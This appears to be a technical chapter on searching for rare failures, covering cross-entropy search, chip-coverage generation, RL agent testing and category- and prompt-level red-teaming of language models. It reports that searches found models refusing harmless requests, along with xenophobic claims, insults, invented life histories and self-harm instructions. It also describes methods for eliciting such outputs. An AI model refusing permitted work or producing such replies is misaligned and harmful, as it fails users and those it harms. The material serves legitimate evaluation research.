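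Robustness can be a poor guide for a search when the quantities have very different scales. Horizontal distances between aircraft are usually much larger than vertical ones, so they can dominate the score. Corso and colleagues note that testers can rescale the quantities if they know each one's range, but they may not know it in advance.

For a language model, the graded score can come from a reward model (a model trained to rate replies) or from a judge like the one in the support-bot example. Two replies that both pass can still get different ratings, but this helps the search only if the rating rises as the inputs get closer to the failure. A deceptive system that misbehaves only on one particular input may leave no near misses for the search to follow.

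### Events that no test has hit

Chip designers face the same problem when they test a design in simulation before manufacturing it. They list events that the tests should cause at least once, such as a buffer filling up. *How To Catch A Lion In The Desert* (2019) calls hitting every event on the list one of a verification team's most difficult and time-consuming tasks. In coverage-directed generation, a computer searches for generator settings, called test templates, that are likely to produce an event that no test has yet caused. The event need not be a failure, but the search works the same way, with p(θ) as the chance that a test from template θ hits the event.

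If no test has ever hit the event, every template scores zero. *Automatic Scalable System for the Coverage-Directed Generation (CDG) Problem*, by Gal, Haber and colleagues, describes a system built by IBM and the University of British Columbia that replaces the real target with an approximate one, based on neighbouring events that tests have already hit. If no test has filled a buffer of 16 entries, for example, the search could look for templates that often put 12 or 13 entries in it. The system first searches coarsely for the parameters that matter and then tunes their values. Gal and colleagues used it on parts of high-end processors.

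In *Using DNNs and Smart Sampling for Coverage Closure Acceleration*, Haber, Ziv and Gal (2020) extended the search from one event to many and used a neural network to speed it up. In *Adaptive Test Generation for Fast Functional Coverage Closure*, Nazi, Huang and colleagues at Google used the chip design itself to find which parameters matter, rather than learning this from earlier tests. They built a graph of which random variables in the generator affect which events, and used it to choose the distributions of those variables. They reported speed-ups of up to 21.7 times.

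Language models now do part of this work. *A Survey on LLM-Integrated Hardware Design Verification* (2026) describes several systems that prompt a model with the events the tests have missed, so that it generates new test inputs. One system, VerilogReader, also gives the model the chip's source code, so the model can infer which inputs would reach an untested branch even if no test has come close to it.

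However, coverage is only a proxy for finding bugs. *CovR* (2026) trains a language model to write test programs and rewards it for coverage. Adding CovR to existing verification workflows raised coverage by 18.95% but raised the detection score for planted errors by only 1.19%. It also exposed some failures that the workflows had missed.

### Learning from a weaker version of the system

Another way to get a useful score is to study a version of the system that fails more often. Uesato and colleagues did this in 2018 with their humanoid and with a simulated racing car, which failed if it hit a wall. They varied the starting conditions (the humanoid's pose or the shape of the track). Even with the starting condition fixed, each episode was partly random, so a starting condition acts as a setting θ with its own failure rate p(θ).

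Early versions of each agent failed often during training. Uesato and colleagues trained a neural network on records from these runs to predict the probability of failure from the starting condition and the stage of training. To test the finished agent, they drew a batch of random starting conditions, ran the one with the highest predicted risk, and repeated this with a new batch until the agent failed. Drawing a new batch each time protected them against errors in the predictor, which might have been wrong about the starting condition it rated riskiest overall.

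They explain why this can work with a simplified model in which the failure rate is a product,

p(θ, agent) = g(θ)·h(agent),

where g measures how difficult the start is and h how failure-prone the agent is. If an early agent fails a thousand times as often as the final one, it supplies the failures needed to learn g a thousand times as fast. The predictor may be badly wrong about h for the final agent, but this does not affect the search, because h changes the predicted risk of every start by the same factor and leaves their order unchanged.

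The results below are medians over five agents of each kind.

| | Racing car | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|
| Episodes to find a failure, random testing | 1,000 | 110,000 |
| Episodes to find a failure, with the predictor | 5 | 33 |
| Reduction in episodes | 198 times | 3,100 times |
| Time, random testing | 2.7 hours | 77 hours |
| Time with the predictor, including training it | about 6 minutes | about 76 minutes |

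Including the time to train the predictor, the search was 27 times faster for the car and 61 times faster for the humanoid. Uesato and colleagues also tried repeating the starting conditions on which the agent had failed during training. For the humanoid, this took a median of about 10,000 episodes to find a failure, far fewer than random testing. But one of the five humanoids had learned to handle all of those starting conditions while still failing on others, so the method found no failures for that agent.

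The predictor depends on the weaker agents failing in similar ways to the final one. Language models also have weaker versions, such as earlier checkpoints and smaller models from the same series. These could help find failures they share with the final model, but not failures that only the most capable model can produce. Later searches on language models have also used reinforcement learning to choose which categories of request to try.

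### When one failure crowds out the others

A search that keeps favouring high scores can end up with only one kind of failure. Suppose replies to emails about being logged out get an average rating of 60, replies about refunds get 50, and all other topics score lower. At first, both topics appear among the kept settings and become more common. But once emails about being logged out make up a fifth of all settings, they fill the top fifth. With α = 0.8, the probability of refund emails then falls to a fifth of its previous value in each round. If it was 20%, it is 0.16% three rounds later. The bot may invent refund policies too, but the search now tests very few refund emails.

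Drawing the parts of a setting independently can cause a similar problem. Suppose the bot fails on Polish emails about refunds and on English emails about being logged out, and the kept settings are split evenly between the two. The update then gives each language and each topic a probability of one half. Because the tester draws language and topic independently, half of the new settings are harmless combinations, such as Polish emails about being logged out. A distribution over pairs of language and topic would avoid this, but it has more probabilities to estimate and so needs more tests.

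Delecki, Corso and Kochenderfer (2023), in *Model-based Validation as Probabilistic Inference*, warn that the cross-entropy method may fail when there are several separate kinds of failure or many parameters. Their alternative runs 10 or 20 searches from different starting points, each guided by how a small change to the disturbances would affect the distance to failure. In tests on a balancing pendulum, a car approaching a pedestrian and a lunar lander, their method found failures in more parts of the search space than random sampling and one other method, but they did not compare it with the cross-entropy method. It requires derivatives through the whole simulation, including the system under test, which a tester who sees only a chatbot's replies cannot calculate.

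A tester with less access can add a penalty for settings close to ones already tried, or run several searches with different targets. *DistXplore* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2023) takes the second approach with image classifiers. It evolves whole sets of images rather than the settings of a generator. One search might start with 100 images of the digit 0 and aim to make them look, to the classifier, like the digit 1. It works as follows:

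1. Make 100 versions of the set by slightly rotating, shifting or brightening the images, within limits meant to keep them recognisable.
2. Run the classifier on each set, and measure how far the distribution of its outputs is from the distribution it gives for real 1s.
3. Keep the closest set unchanged. Build the other sets by combining images from pairs of good sets and altering a few of them again.
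4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for up to 30 rounds.

The distance in step 2 is a graded score, so the search can make progress before the classifier gets any image wrong. Wang and colleagues ran 90 searches per classifier, one for each way of mistaking one of the ten classes for another. On average, the searches found more than twice as many errors as the best of the other tools tested. These errors were also harder to detect than those produced by adversarial attacks. One method for detecting suspicious inputs caught 66% of them, compared with almost all of the adversarial errors.

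### Measuring the winner again

Suppose a tester tries 1,000 settings, runs 16 tests at each, and picks the one with the most failures. Suppose also that all 1,000 settings have the same true failure rate of 5%, so there is no worst setting to find. The results will look roughly like this:

| Failures in 16 tests | Expected number of settings |
|---|---|
| 0 | 440 |
| 1 | 371 |
| 2 | 146 |
| 3 | 36 |
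| 4 or more | 7 |

There is a 99.9% chance that at least one setting shows four or more failures, an apparent failure rate of at least 25%, and a 58% chance that one shows five or more, a rate of at least 31%. The tester would report that a setting fails five times as often as it really does, and might add a plausible explanation of why, for example, long, angry Polish emails are difficult.

The 16 tests at any one setting give an unbiased estimate of its failure rate, but choosing the highest of 1,000 estimates favours settings that happened to fail more often than usual. Trying more settings makes this selection error larger, and running more tests at each makes it smaller.

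The remedy is to measure the winning setting again on fresh inputs and ignore the original 16 results. In 200 new tests, a setting with a true failure rate of 5% will fail about ten times and almost never more than 20. These tests add little to a search that has already used 16,000. O'Kelly and colleagues did the same on a larger scale. They chose the round whose distribution had produced the most dangerous results, then measured that distribution with 100,000 new simulations.

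Fresh tests also help to find a setting that really is worse. Suppose one of the 1,000 settings fails 25% of the time and the rest fail 5% of the time. If the tester retests only the settings with at least four failures, there will be about eight, with a 60% chance of including the bad one. If the tester retests every setting with at least two failures, that chance rises to 94%, but there will be about 190 settings to retest. At 50 tests each, this takes about 9,500 more tests.

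Choosing the worst setting from the second set of results repeats the same error on a smaller scale. If the tester retests 20 settings on 200 inputs each, and all have a true failure rate of 5%, the worst will typically show about 16 failures, or 8%. To report a failure rate for the chosen setting, the tester needs a third set of inputs that was not used to choose it.

A tester with a generator can easily draw fresh inputs by keeping the winning setting and running it again. DistXplore's searches end with a fixed set of 100 images and no generator to supply more of the same kind. The images show that the classifier makes errors on them, but the tester can't check the failure rate on fresh images. Fresh inputs also don't correct a faulty failure check, which will make the same mistakes on them.

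## Searching over kinds of user request

The generator for the support bot had four parameters with fixed options, so a search could only isolate failures that depended on language, length, tone or topic. If the bot failed whenever a customer asked for a numbered list, none of the 360 settings would have isolated those emails. In *Abstractive Red-Teaming of Language Model Character*, Rahn, Qi and colleagues (2026) avoid this limit by using plain-language descriptions as settings, such as "The query is in Chinese. The query asks about family roles." They call each description a category, each sentence in it an attribute, and a user's message a query.

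They wanted to find ordinary queries that make an assistant break one of 12 principles, such as "The assistant should not be sexist." They took the principles from the constitution Anthropic published in 2023 for its Claude models.

### Learning the generators from public queries

The method uses two language models to produce test inputs. The category generator writes categories at random, so it serves as the setting distribution. The query generator takes a category and writes queries that fit it. Given the category "The query asks about a red object. The query contains a spelling ...", it might write "how much monee does a firetruck cost?"

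Rahn and colleagues trained both models from Qwen3-8B-Base, a small open model, on 1.4 million public queries. About 85% of these came from WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M, two collections of real conversations with chatbots. They kept only the first message of each conversation and removed exact duplicates and some spam.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet then wrote ten attributes for each query, covering its content, tone, style and formatting. Rahn and colleagues split these into four categories of one, two, three and four attributes. The query generator learned to write the original query when given any of the four categories, and the category generator learned to write categories like these.

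### Scoring a category

To score a category, the query generator writes 16 queries and the model under test answers each one. A reward model then rates how badly each reply y to a query x breaks the principle, and the category's score is the mean:

R(c) = (1/16)·Σ r(x_i, y_i).

Each principle has its own reward model. To train it, Rahn and colleagues mixed random categories with ones that Claude 3.7 Sonnet thought likely to cause violations, and generated queries from both. Claude wrote several replies to each query, ranging from good to very bad. GPT-4.1-Mini then looked at two query-reply pairs at a time and chose the worse one. The reward model learned scores that predict these choices:

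Pr(A is worse than B) = 1/(1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)).

If A scores one point higher than B, the judge should pick A as worse 73% of the time. If the gap is three points, it should do so 95% of the time. Only differences between scores are meaningful, because the zero point is arbitrary.

The easiest way to get a very rude reply is to ask for one, so Rahn and colleagues trained a filter model to rate how innocent each query is. Queries rated below a threshold τ get the lowest possible score, whatever the reply. When τ is low, the search mostly finds queries from people trying to provoke the model, but when τ is high, it has to find innocent queries that still get bad replies.

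### Category-Level RL

The first of the two search algorithms, Category-Level RL (CRL), trains the category generator by reinforcement learning, which makes outputs more likely when they earn a high reward. Each step works as follows:

1. The category generator writes 16 categories, arranged in eight pairs.
2. The query generator writes 16 queries for each category, and the model under test answers them.
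3. The reward model scores the replies, and each category receives the highest of its 16 scores.
4. Within each pair, training makes the higher-scoring category more likely and the other one less likely. The strength of the push is proportional to the difference between their scores.

Each step uses 256 queries, so the budget of 102,400 queries allows 400 steps. As in the cross-entropy method, the setting distribution gradually moves towards settings that score well. But the distribution is now a language model, so it can learn that two attributes score well together and can write categories that nobody listed in advance.

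CRL changes only the category generator, so it can control only the kind of query that is generated. The query generator stays fixed, and because it was trained on real users' messages, its queries still resemble them. A search that optimised the queries directly could end up with a strange string of characters or one carefully worded trick.

This protection weakens as categories gain attributes, because a category with enough of them describes little more than a single prompt. CRL tends to keep adding attributes, sometimes ten or more, and Rahn and colleagues found that the queries became more alike late in a run.

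Step 3 uses the maximum even though the final comparison uses the mean. Rahn and colleagues found that training on the maximum produced categories with higher means than training on the mean did, probably because the maximum gives a clearer signal while failures are still rare. Suppose 15 replies in a category score −4 and one scores 8. The mean is −3.25, only slightly above the −4 of a category with no failures, but the maximum is 8. If 5% of a category's replies are bad, a sample of 16 has a 56% chance of including at least one. The maximum also tends to rise as bad replies become more common, so it can keep guiding the search after the first failure.

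### Query-Category Iteration

The other algorithm, Query-Category Iteration (QCI), doesn't train anything during the search. It keeps a pool of the five worst query-reply pairs found so far and asks a language model what the queries have in common:

1. Draw 240 random categories, write one query for each, and score the replies. Put the five highest-scoring pairs in the pool.
2. Show the pool to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which writes five attributes that the queries share. These form the current category.
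3. Write 240 new queries. Forty come from new random categories, 40 from single attributes of the current category, 40 from pairs of its attributes, and so on up to all five.
4. Score the replies, add the new pairs to the pool, keep the best five, and go back to step 2.

Step 3 helps separate the attributes that matter from those that don't. Suppose the current category is polite requests for a numbered list of prison survival tools. If impolite queries get equally bad replies, some will enter the pool, and Claude will probably leave politeness out of the next category.

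Each search quickly settles on whatever its first random queries found, so Rahn and colleagues run 15 searches at once and take the best category from any of them. This uses 3,600 queries per round, and the whole budget covers fewer than 30 rounds.

### How much better than random sampling

Rahn and colleagues compared both algorithms with random sampling, which draws categories from the untrained category generator and keeps the best. Random sampling had the same budget as the algorithms, enough to test 6,400 categories with 16 queries each. The table shows the mean score of the best category, averaged over three runs.

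| Principle and model | Random sampling | CRL | QCI |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI supremacy, Llama-3.1-8B | 2.87 | 11.7 | 10.9 |
| AI supremacy, GPT-4.1-Mini | 1.46 | 10.9 | 10.1 |
| Illegal activity, Llama-3.1-8B | −2.25 | 3.21 | 1.58 |
| Illegal activity, GPT-4.1-Mini | −1.63 | 2.40 | 2.13 |
| Religious discrimination, Llama-3.1-8B | −0.90 | 4.84 | 5.32 |
| Religious discrimination, GPT-4.1-Mini | −1.71 | 2.57 | 2.82 |

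Gemma and Qwen models gave similar results. Both algorithms beat random sampling on all 12 principles for Llama, and CRL scored higher than QCI on 11 of them. QCI improved faster, so it is better for a tester with a small budget. Some differences between them could be noise. For example, CRL's 3.21 has a standard error of 1.5. Selection error inflates every figure in the table, but random sampling had at least as many categories to choose from as the other two, so selection error can't explain their lead.

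A more serious limitation is that Rahn and colleagues made these comparisons with the filter switched off, so the scores include categories that openly ask for bad behaviour. For the principle against abusing the user, CRL's best category for GPT-4.1-Mini told the model to be rude and aggressive, contained Spanish swearing, and had more than ten other attributes. It scored 9.1, and the model insulted the user in Spanish. The table shows that the algorithms are good at raising the score, but not how much faster than random sampling they find innocent queries that lead to bad behaviour.

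### Two categories the searches found

With the filter on, the searches found surprising failures in all seven models that Rahn and colleagues tested. The three Claude models among them were not part of the numerical comparison.

One category for Claude 3.5 Haiku had four attributes. The query is in Russian, asks for negative aspects of Paris, requests honest information based on tourists' complaints, and specifies how many points to list. Many replies named "aggressive migrants" as one of the city's problems. A judge model found that 29% of replies contained the claim that migrants are a problem. This percentage estimates the member failure rate p(θ), which the reward scores do not provide.

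Rahn and colleagues then changed one attribute at a time, trying five alternatives for each. They replaced Russian with languages such as Ukrainian and Polish, Paris with cities such as Rome and Tokyo, tourists with groups such as tour guides, and the number of points with other instructions such as a word count. All 20 changes lowered the rate, so asking about the drawbacks of a city was only part of the cause.

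Claude Sonnet 4 broke the principle that an assistant should not imply that it has a life history when responding to a category of short requests, written in Chinese, for a casual essay of a given length about the Spring Festival. In many of the essays, the model fondly recalled a childhood and parents in China. Rahn and colleagues removed the category's attributes one by one, each time dropping the one that mattered least. They removed the shortness of the request first, then the essay's length, then Chinese, then the casual style. The model claimed a family less often as they removed more attributes.

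Not everyone would count this as a failure. A person who asks for a chatty essay about a holiday may expect a first-person story and not take it as a claim about the model's own past. The searches also found that Llama wrote sexist and racist text when asked for an advertisement that authentically reflected the attitudes of the 1950s. The reward model scores such replies as violations because it was trained on the bare principle, so someone has to read them and decide which matter.

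### From scores to failures in real use

The scores of 11.7 for AI supremacy and 3.21 for illegal activity come from different reward models with different zero points, so they do not show that Llama breaks the first principle more often. Even within one principle, a category can score highly because most replies are mildly bad or because a few are terrible. To get a failure rate, a tester has to define the failure as a yes-or-no question and count how often it occurs, as Rahn and colleagues did for Paris.

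As with the support bot, the number of failures in real use also depends on w, the share of real queries that fit the category. If one query in a million fits the Paris category, a service that answers a billion queries a month will produce about 290 answers a month that blame migrants. If only one in ten billion fits, it will produce about one such answer every three years.

Rahn and colleagues point out that a category of request can matter because the model often fails on it or because many people make requests of that kind. Their searches score only how often the model fails. Making a category more specific often raises the failure rate p(θ) but lowers the share of requests w, so the category with the highest score may not cause the most harm.

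The category generator can't supply w. It was trained on public chat logs, which may differ from a particular product's traffic, and removing duplicates also removed much of the information about which queries are common. A tester needs real traffic to measure w, and the extreme-value methods that forecast failures at a larger scale need it too. The query generator also has narrower support than real use. It was trained only on the first messages of conversations, so it can't produce a failure that develops over twenty turns.

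### Why odd combinations of attributes matter

A language, a city and a request for a certain number of points can together change the attitude to migrants in a model's answers. In a summary of their work, Rahn and colleagues suspect that the cause may be a side effect of how developers turn a raw language model into an assistant. *Chunky Post-Training* (Murray, Qi and colleagues, 2026) describes this side effect.

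Developers do this by training the model on many separate datasets, or chunks, each meant to teach one behaviour, such as writing code or refusing harmful requests. The examples in a chunk often share other features by accident. The data doesn't show which features the developers cared about, so the model may learn to produce the behaviour whenever the accidental ones appear. For example, when asked "Is 5+8=13?", Claude Haiku 4.5 replied that this was incorrect and that the correct answer was 5+8=13.

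Murray and colleagues could trace some of these habits to their source in the training data of Tülu 3, a model whose developers released all of that data. Tülu 3 sometimes answers formally worded questions with unnecessary code. The word "elucidate" appears about 2,000 times in its data, and 85% of those uses come from a single coding dataset. To find such links, they had a language model describe every training query and response. They then looked up the 1,000 response descriptions closest to the unwanted behaviour and counted which features were shared by the queries that led to those responses. For the unnecessary code, 831 of the 1,000 queries used formal and elaborate wording.

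This is only a correlation, but Murray and colleagues directly tested the cause of another habit. About 250 training examples taught Tülu 3 to reject false claims in questions about inventions, such as one asking when James Watt invented the airplane. The model also learned to deny true claims, such as that Benjamin Franklin invented the lightning rod. Murray and colleagues retrained it with different mixtures of examples. It denied fewer true claims when they removed some of the rejections or added questions about real inventions with correct answers. It still rejected over 90% of the false claims in every case.

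This may explain why combinations can matter more than single attributes. Russian queries and requests for lists each appear in many chunks, so no one chunk determines how the model responds to them. A particular language, topic and format may occur together in only one chunk, and the model may respond to that combination the way it learned to from that chunk. The experiments don't test this directly, since they cover single features and phrasings in one open model. Nobody outside Anthropic can check whether Claude 3.5 Haiku's training data contains something that would explain the Paris replies.

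Murray and colleagues also built a simpler search over attributes, SURF, which needs no training and only has to see the model's replies:

1. Draw up to five attributes from a large pool, with all of them equally likely in the first round.
2. Have a language model write a query that fits them. Do this about 360 times per round.
3. Have a judge model rate each reply from 0 to 100 against a written description of the failure.
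4. Keep the highest-scoring queries so far. Give each attribute a weight equal to the total score of the kept queries it helped to produce, and draw from these weights in the next round.

If an attribute was used to generate two kept queries with scores of 90 and 80, its weight is 170. SURF draws attributes separately, so, like the cross-entropy method, it can mix parts of two unrelated failures. Murray and colleagues usually run 15 searches in parallel, and these tend to settle on different kinds of query. They suggest that SURF may explore more widely than Petri and Bloom, two tools in which one language model audits another, starting from given scenarios.

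They used SURF to look for five kinds of misplaced behaviour in seven models and examined the 75 best queries from each search. For Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.1, all 75 led to refusals of harmless requests, but for Claude Opus 4.5 only 1% did. Unwanted mathematics was the hardest to find, and at most 24% of the best queries produced it in any model. Because these percentages cover only the best queries from each search, they don't measure how often the models refuse ordinary users.

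### Searching for single prompts

Other methods search for individual prompts. Li, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Language Model Behaviors with Investigator Agents*, train a language model, the investigator, to write a prompt that will produce a given response. Training has three stages:

1. Collect prompts and the target model's responses to them, then train the investigator to guess the prompt from the response.
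2. Have the investigator write several prompts for each desired response, and train it to prefer those that make the target more likely to give that response.
3. Repeat the second stage from the same starting point, with a penalty for prompts that earlier investigators would have been likely to write.

The last stage is meant to stop one successful strategy from crowding out the others. After the second stage, some investigators mostly wrote "repeat after me" followed by the response they wanted, which works but reveals little about the target. With the penalty on such prompts, the next investigators found other strategies, such as starting a text that the desired response would naturally continue. The full training objective also rewards fluency, because searches over prompts often end in gibberish.

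To produce a behaviour rather than exact words, the investigator writes a response showing that behaviour, then looks for a prompt that leads to it. Li and colleagues gave it 3,600 targets based on common misconceptions, such as that red makes bulls angry. With 25 attempts per target, it got Llama-3.1 8B to support the misconception in 85% of cases. It also succeeded for 81% of 3,804 descriptions of disturbed behaviour taken from a psychiatric manual.

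Most of this success came from the first stage, which on its own reached 82% and 76%. The judge was the same Llama model that Li and colleagues were testing. One prompt, written to support the claim that vampire bites turn people into vampires, was a dramatic first-person account of being bitten. Llama played along, but that doesn't mean it believed the claim.

### When the target almost never fails

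An investigator trained on failures gets no useful signal if the target almost never fails. In the talk *Scalable Oversight and Understanding*, Schwettmann describes how Transluce, a non-profit research lab, deals with this by having a separate proposal model write responses that show the behaviour, which provide a smoother reward. Transluce calls the resulting quantity the propensity bound. According to Transluce's entry on 3Blue1Brown's *3b1b Talent*, this is a lower bound on how often, and how much, a model's responses meet criteria written in plain language.

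The standard way to build such a bound uses Jensen's inequality. Let p(y|x) be the probability that the target gives response y to prompt x, and let s(y), between 0 and 1, measure how strongly y shows the behaviour. The target's average score on the prompt is S(x) = Σ p(y|x)·s(y), summed over all responses. If the proposal model writes responses with probability q(y|x), then

log S(x) ≥ E_q[log p(y|x) + log s(y) − log q(y|x)],

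where E_q is the average over the proposal model's responses.

The simplest case is a proposal model that always writes the same dangerous response, with s(y) = 1. The bound then reduces to S(x) ≥ p(y|x), which holds because the target's chance of giving some dangerous response is at least its chance of giving that one. Suppose the target would write it with probability one in a million after one prompt and one in a billion after another. Twenty sampled responses would almost certainly be harmless for both prompts, but the bounds differ by a factor of 1,000, so the search can favour the first prompt.

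Calculating the bound requires the target model's probabilities for each response. Transluce used the bound on open-weight models such as Llama and Qwen. Schwettmann reports that it helped find a prompt from a simulated depressed user to which a Qwen model replied with instructions for self-harm.

A single prompt like this doesn't show which of its features affect the response. Schwettmann describes early work on controlled sweeps, which vary the features of a prompt the search has found and measure the effect of each. For the depressed user, a sweep might change the user's age, mood or way of asking while keeping the rest the same. This turns one prompt into a small family of settings. Schwettmann adds that these methods don't show how likely the situations are in real use.

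*WeirdChat* (Chowdhury, Laidlaw and colleagues, 2026), a more recent catalogue from Transluce, builds families from individual prompts on a much larger scale. The researchers searched for single prompts that made six open-weight models misbehave, grouped similar prompts into more than 1,300 patterns, and sampled many new responses to estimate how often each behaviour occurs. The behaviours occur anywhere from 1% of the time to nearly always. In one case, DeepSeek-V4-Flash answered in Russian when asked an English question about an overcrowded lifeboat. They also found that the searches exploited gaps in the judge's instructions. For example, an early version of the self-harm judge counted advice to put ice on the skin as harmful.

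### Choosing between categories and prompts

Rahn and colleagues object that failures found by optimising single prompts may depend on the exact wording, which no real user is likely to repeat. The concern is fair for prompts trained to produce an exact response, but a tester can check whether it applies. Murray and colleagues reworded each of SURF's best 45 prompts from nine searches in 20 ways and sampled 100 replies to each version. Rewording lowered the average failure rate only slightly, and the rate was generally in the tens of percent, except in the search for unwanted mathematics.

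Category search ends with a working generator and a plain description, which the tester can use to look for similar queries in real traffic or to write new training examples. It suits a tester who wants to know which ordinary requests go wrong. An investigator suits a tester with a long list of specific behaviours to check, because once trained it can write prompts for a new target without another search. The propensity bound can reach much rarer behaviours than either method, but the tester needs access to the target's probabilities.

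### Failures without a common description

An October 2026 experiment on Qwen3-32B suggests that failures sometimes don't share features that someone can put into words, although category search assumes they do. In *Many Perturbations, Shared Failure Dynamics*, Hu, Wang and colleagues studied multiple-choice questions that the model answers correctly but gets wrong when they are reworded. They predicted these failures from three measurements: how strongly the model preferred the right answer to the original question, how much the new wording changed its internal state, and how much that change grew between two later layers.

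They used this prediction to guide a search for risky rewordings of 241 new questions, without using information about whether the model's answers were right. The model failed on 20.02% of the final candidates, compared with 2.49% of rewordings classed as low-risk by the same score. This eightfold difference overstates the gain over ordinary testing, because the comparison group was chosen to be safe. In an earlier set of questions with six standard types of rewording, the model failed 8.06% of the time.

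The search made failures more common, but Hu and colleagues did not find a new type of rewording that they could reuse on other questions. The risky candidates had similar internal measurements but shared no recognisable style or sentence structure. A tester could use the score to find more of them, but could not describe a category that would generate them.

Another of their experiments, on a different set of questions, shows how much such failures can depend on details such as the order of the answer options. Of 32 rewordings that caused an error in at least one of the four orders tested, 28 did so in only one, and none did so in all four.

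## Choosing ranges and combinations of parameters

A search can find only failures triggered by inputs that its allowed settings can produce. If the support bot invents policies in reply to emails of more than 2,000 words and the generator never writes more than 500, no search over its settings will find this failure. The tester could raise the limit to 100,000 words, but then most test emails would be far longer than any a customer would send.

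### Why realistic inputs become rare

Suppose a generator draws 20 parameters independently, and half of each parameter's range is realistic. The chance that all 20 values are realistic is (1/2)^20, or about one in a million. With k independent parameters and a realistic share s of each range, the chance is s^k.

| Realistic share of each range | Inputs that are realistic in all 20 respects |
|---|---|
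| 50% | one in a million |
| 90% | 12% |
| 95% | 36% |
| 99% | 82% |

Ranges that each cover nearly all real values of a parameter can together exclude most real inputs. Suppose a tester sets ranges for 20 parameters, each leaving out only the most extreme 5% of values found in real inputs. If the parameters vary independently in real use, about 64% of real inputs will have at least one value outside these ranges.

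Wide ranges cause more trouble when the search learns from its results. Suppose the bot fails on 0.1% of realistic emails and 30% of meaningless ones. The cross-entropy method would soon generate almost only meaningless emails. O'Kelly and colleagues guarded against this in their highway simulations by allowing only small changes to the other drivers' behaviour.

### Combinations that cannot happen

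Even if every range is realistic, drawing the parameters independently can produce impossible inputs. Suppose 10% of the bot's customers joined this week and 10% of emails complain about a problem that has lasted more than a month. If a generator draws the two separately, 1% of its emails will be from new customers with month-old problems. The bot may well reply oddly to such an email, and the tester will have to work out that no customer could have sent it.

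Independent draws also make some real combinations too rare. Suppose 1% of emails are in Danish, 1% come from customers with a Danish billing address, and these are the same emails. A failure that needs both features could occur in 1% of real emails, but the generator would combine them in only 1 in 10,000 emails.

A tester can write rules to forbid impossible pairs of values, but most dependence between parameters only makes some pairs more likely than others. For example, drivers tend to leave longer gaps at higher speeds, although some don't. To reproduce this, the tester needs a joint distribution, which gives the probability of each combination of values.

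De Gelder, Hof and colleagues (2022) point out in *Scenario Parameter Generation Method and Scenario Representativeness Metric* that generated traffic can have the right distribution of speeds and the right distribution of gaps but pair speeds with the wrong gaps. Checking each parameter separately will not reveal this error.

### Ranges for driving tests

Engineers who test self-driving cars describe a situation at three levels of detail. A functional scenario is a description in words, such as "another car cuts in ahead". A logical scenario adds parameters and their ranges, such as a gap of 5 to 60 metres. A concrete scenario gives every parameter one value. A logical scenario therefore defines a family, and a concrete scenario is one setting of its parameters, which produces a single input if nothing else in the simulation is random.

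Under UN Regulation 157 (2021), systems that keep a car in its lane without a human driver must avoid any collision that is reasonably foreseeable and preventable. To decide which collisions are preventable, the regulation proposes simulating a skilled and attentive human driver in three types of scenario: a car cuts in, a car ahead leaves the lane and reveals a slower or stationary one, or the car ahead brakes. One of its driver models reacts 0.6 seconds after the time to collision falls below two seconds, then brakes at up to 7.59 m/s².

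In the regulation's cut-in scenario, the parameters are the initial gap, the speeds of the two cars and the sideways speed of the car cutting in, whose forward speed stays constant. De Gelder and Op den Camp (2024) note in *Scenario-based assessment of automated driving systems* that the regulation gives no reason for choosing these parameters, and that many research papers don't justify theirs either.

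The choice of which parameters to include can matter a great deal. Suppose the car under test is travelling at 30 m/s when another car pulls in 20 metres ahead at 25 m/s. If neither changes speed, they collide after four seconds. If the other car brakes at 3 m/s² as it pulls in, they collide after about 2.3 seconds. A scenario that assumes constant speed cannot represent the second case, however wide its ranges are.

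To measure such effects, de Gelder and Op den Camp took real manoeuvres from drone recordings of about 110,000 vehicles on German motorways. They simulated each manoeuvre twice, once as recorded and once in simplified form. They then calculated recall, the share of failures in the recorded versions that also occurred in the simplified ones, and precision, the share of failures in the simplified versions that also occurred in the recorded ones. Low recall means the simplified tests miss failures, and low precision means they create failures that the real manoeuvre would not have caused.

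One study used four driver models and three definitions of failure, and tried seven sets of parameters for cut-ins. The choice of parameters significantly changed the results, though how much depended on the type of scenario, the driver model and the definition of failure. Some alternatives, such as adding a constant acceleration for the other car, matched the recorded manoeuvres more closely than the regulation's parameters did.

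The recordings contained no collisions or near-collisions, so de Gelder and Op den Camp had to shorten the time gap between the cars artificially, in steps from 2 seconds to 0.2, to get any failures. Ordinary traffic shows which speeds and gaps are common, but it provides much less information about the dangerous extremes that a tester most wants to include.

### Fitting a joint distribution to recorded traffic

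The 2022 method from de Gelder and colleagues estimates the joint distribution without assuming its shape in advance:

1. Describe each recorded scenario by a long list of numbers, such as a car's speed at many moments and the duration of the manoeuvre.
2. Replace the list with a few new parameters, using singular value decomposition. The first new parameter captures as much of the variation between scenarios as any one parameter can, the second captures as much as possible of what remains, and so on. Keep the first d.
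3. Estimate the joint distribution of these d parameters.
4. Draw new values from it and convert them back into speeds and positions.

A car's speed at one moment is very close to its speed a moment later, so drawing the speeds independently would produce a car that jumps between speeds. Estimating a joint distribution over hundreds of parameters would avoid this but take far more recordings than anyone has, which is why step 2 is necessary. Increasing d adds detail to the scenarios but eventually makes the estimate in step 3 unreliable.

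Step 3 uses kernel density estimation, which places a small bell-shaped bump K_H on each of the N recorded scenarios v_i and averages them:

f(v) = (1/N)·Σ K_H(v − v_i).

To draw from this distribution, a computer picks a recorded scenario at random and shifts its parameters slightly. The new scenario starts from a real combination, so a high speed usually keeps the long gap recorded with it. The width of the bumps, H, controls how far a new scenario can stray from the recorded one. Very narrow bumps produce near-copies of the recordings, while very wide ones bring back the unrealistic combinations.

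To check the result, de Gelder and colleagues use the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far the generated scenarios would have to move, on average, to match the recorded ones. This compares whole scenarios, so it can detect wrong pairings of speed and gap that checking each separately would miss.

A tester may also want to fix a relationship exactly, such as both cars starting at the same speed. *Constrained Sampling from a Kernel Density Estimator to Generate Scenarios* (2021) gives a way to draw from the fitted distribution under any such linear constraint. More recently, *Comparing Normalizing Flows with Kernel Density Estimation in Estimating Risk* (2025) compares the bumps with a possible replacement, normalising flows, which are neural networks that reshape a simple distribution into a complicated one.

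### Learning from ordinary inputs, then inverting

A distribution fitted to real data favours common inputs, but a tester may want rare ones. *Inputs from Hell*, by Soremekun, Pavese and colleagues, uses the same sample of files to generate both. The method starts with a grammar, a set of rules that lists the options for building a valid input, such as the kinds of statement a program may contain. It counts how often each option appears in the sample files and uses the proportions as probabilities.

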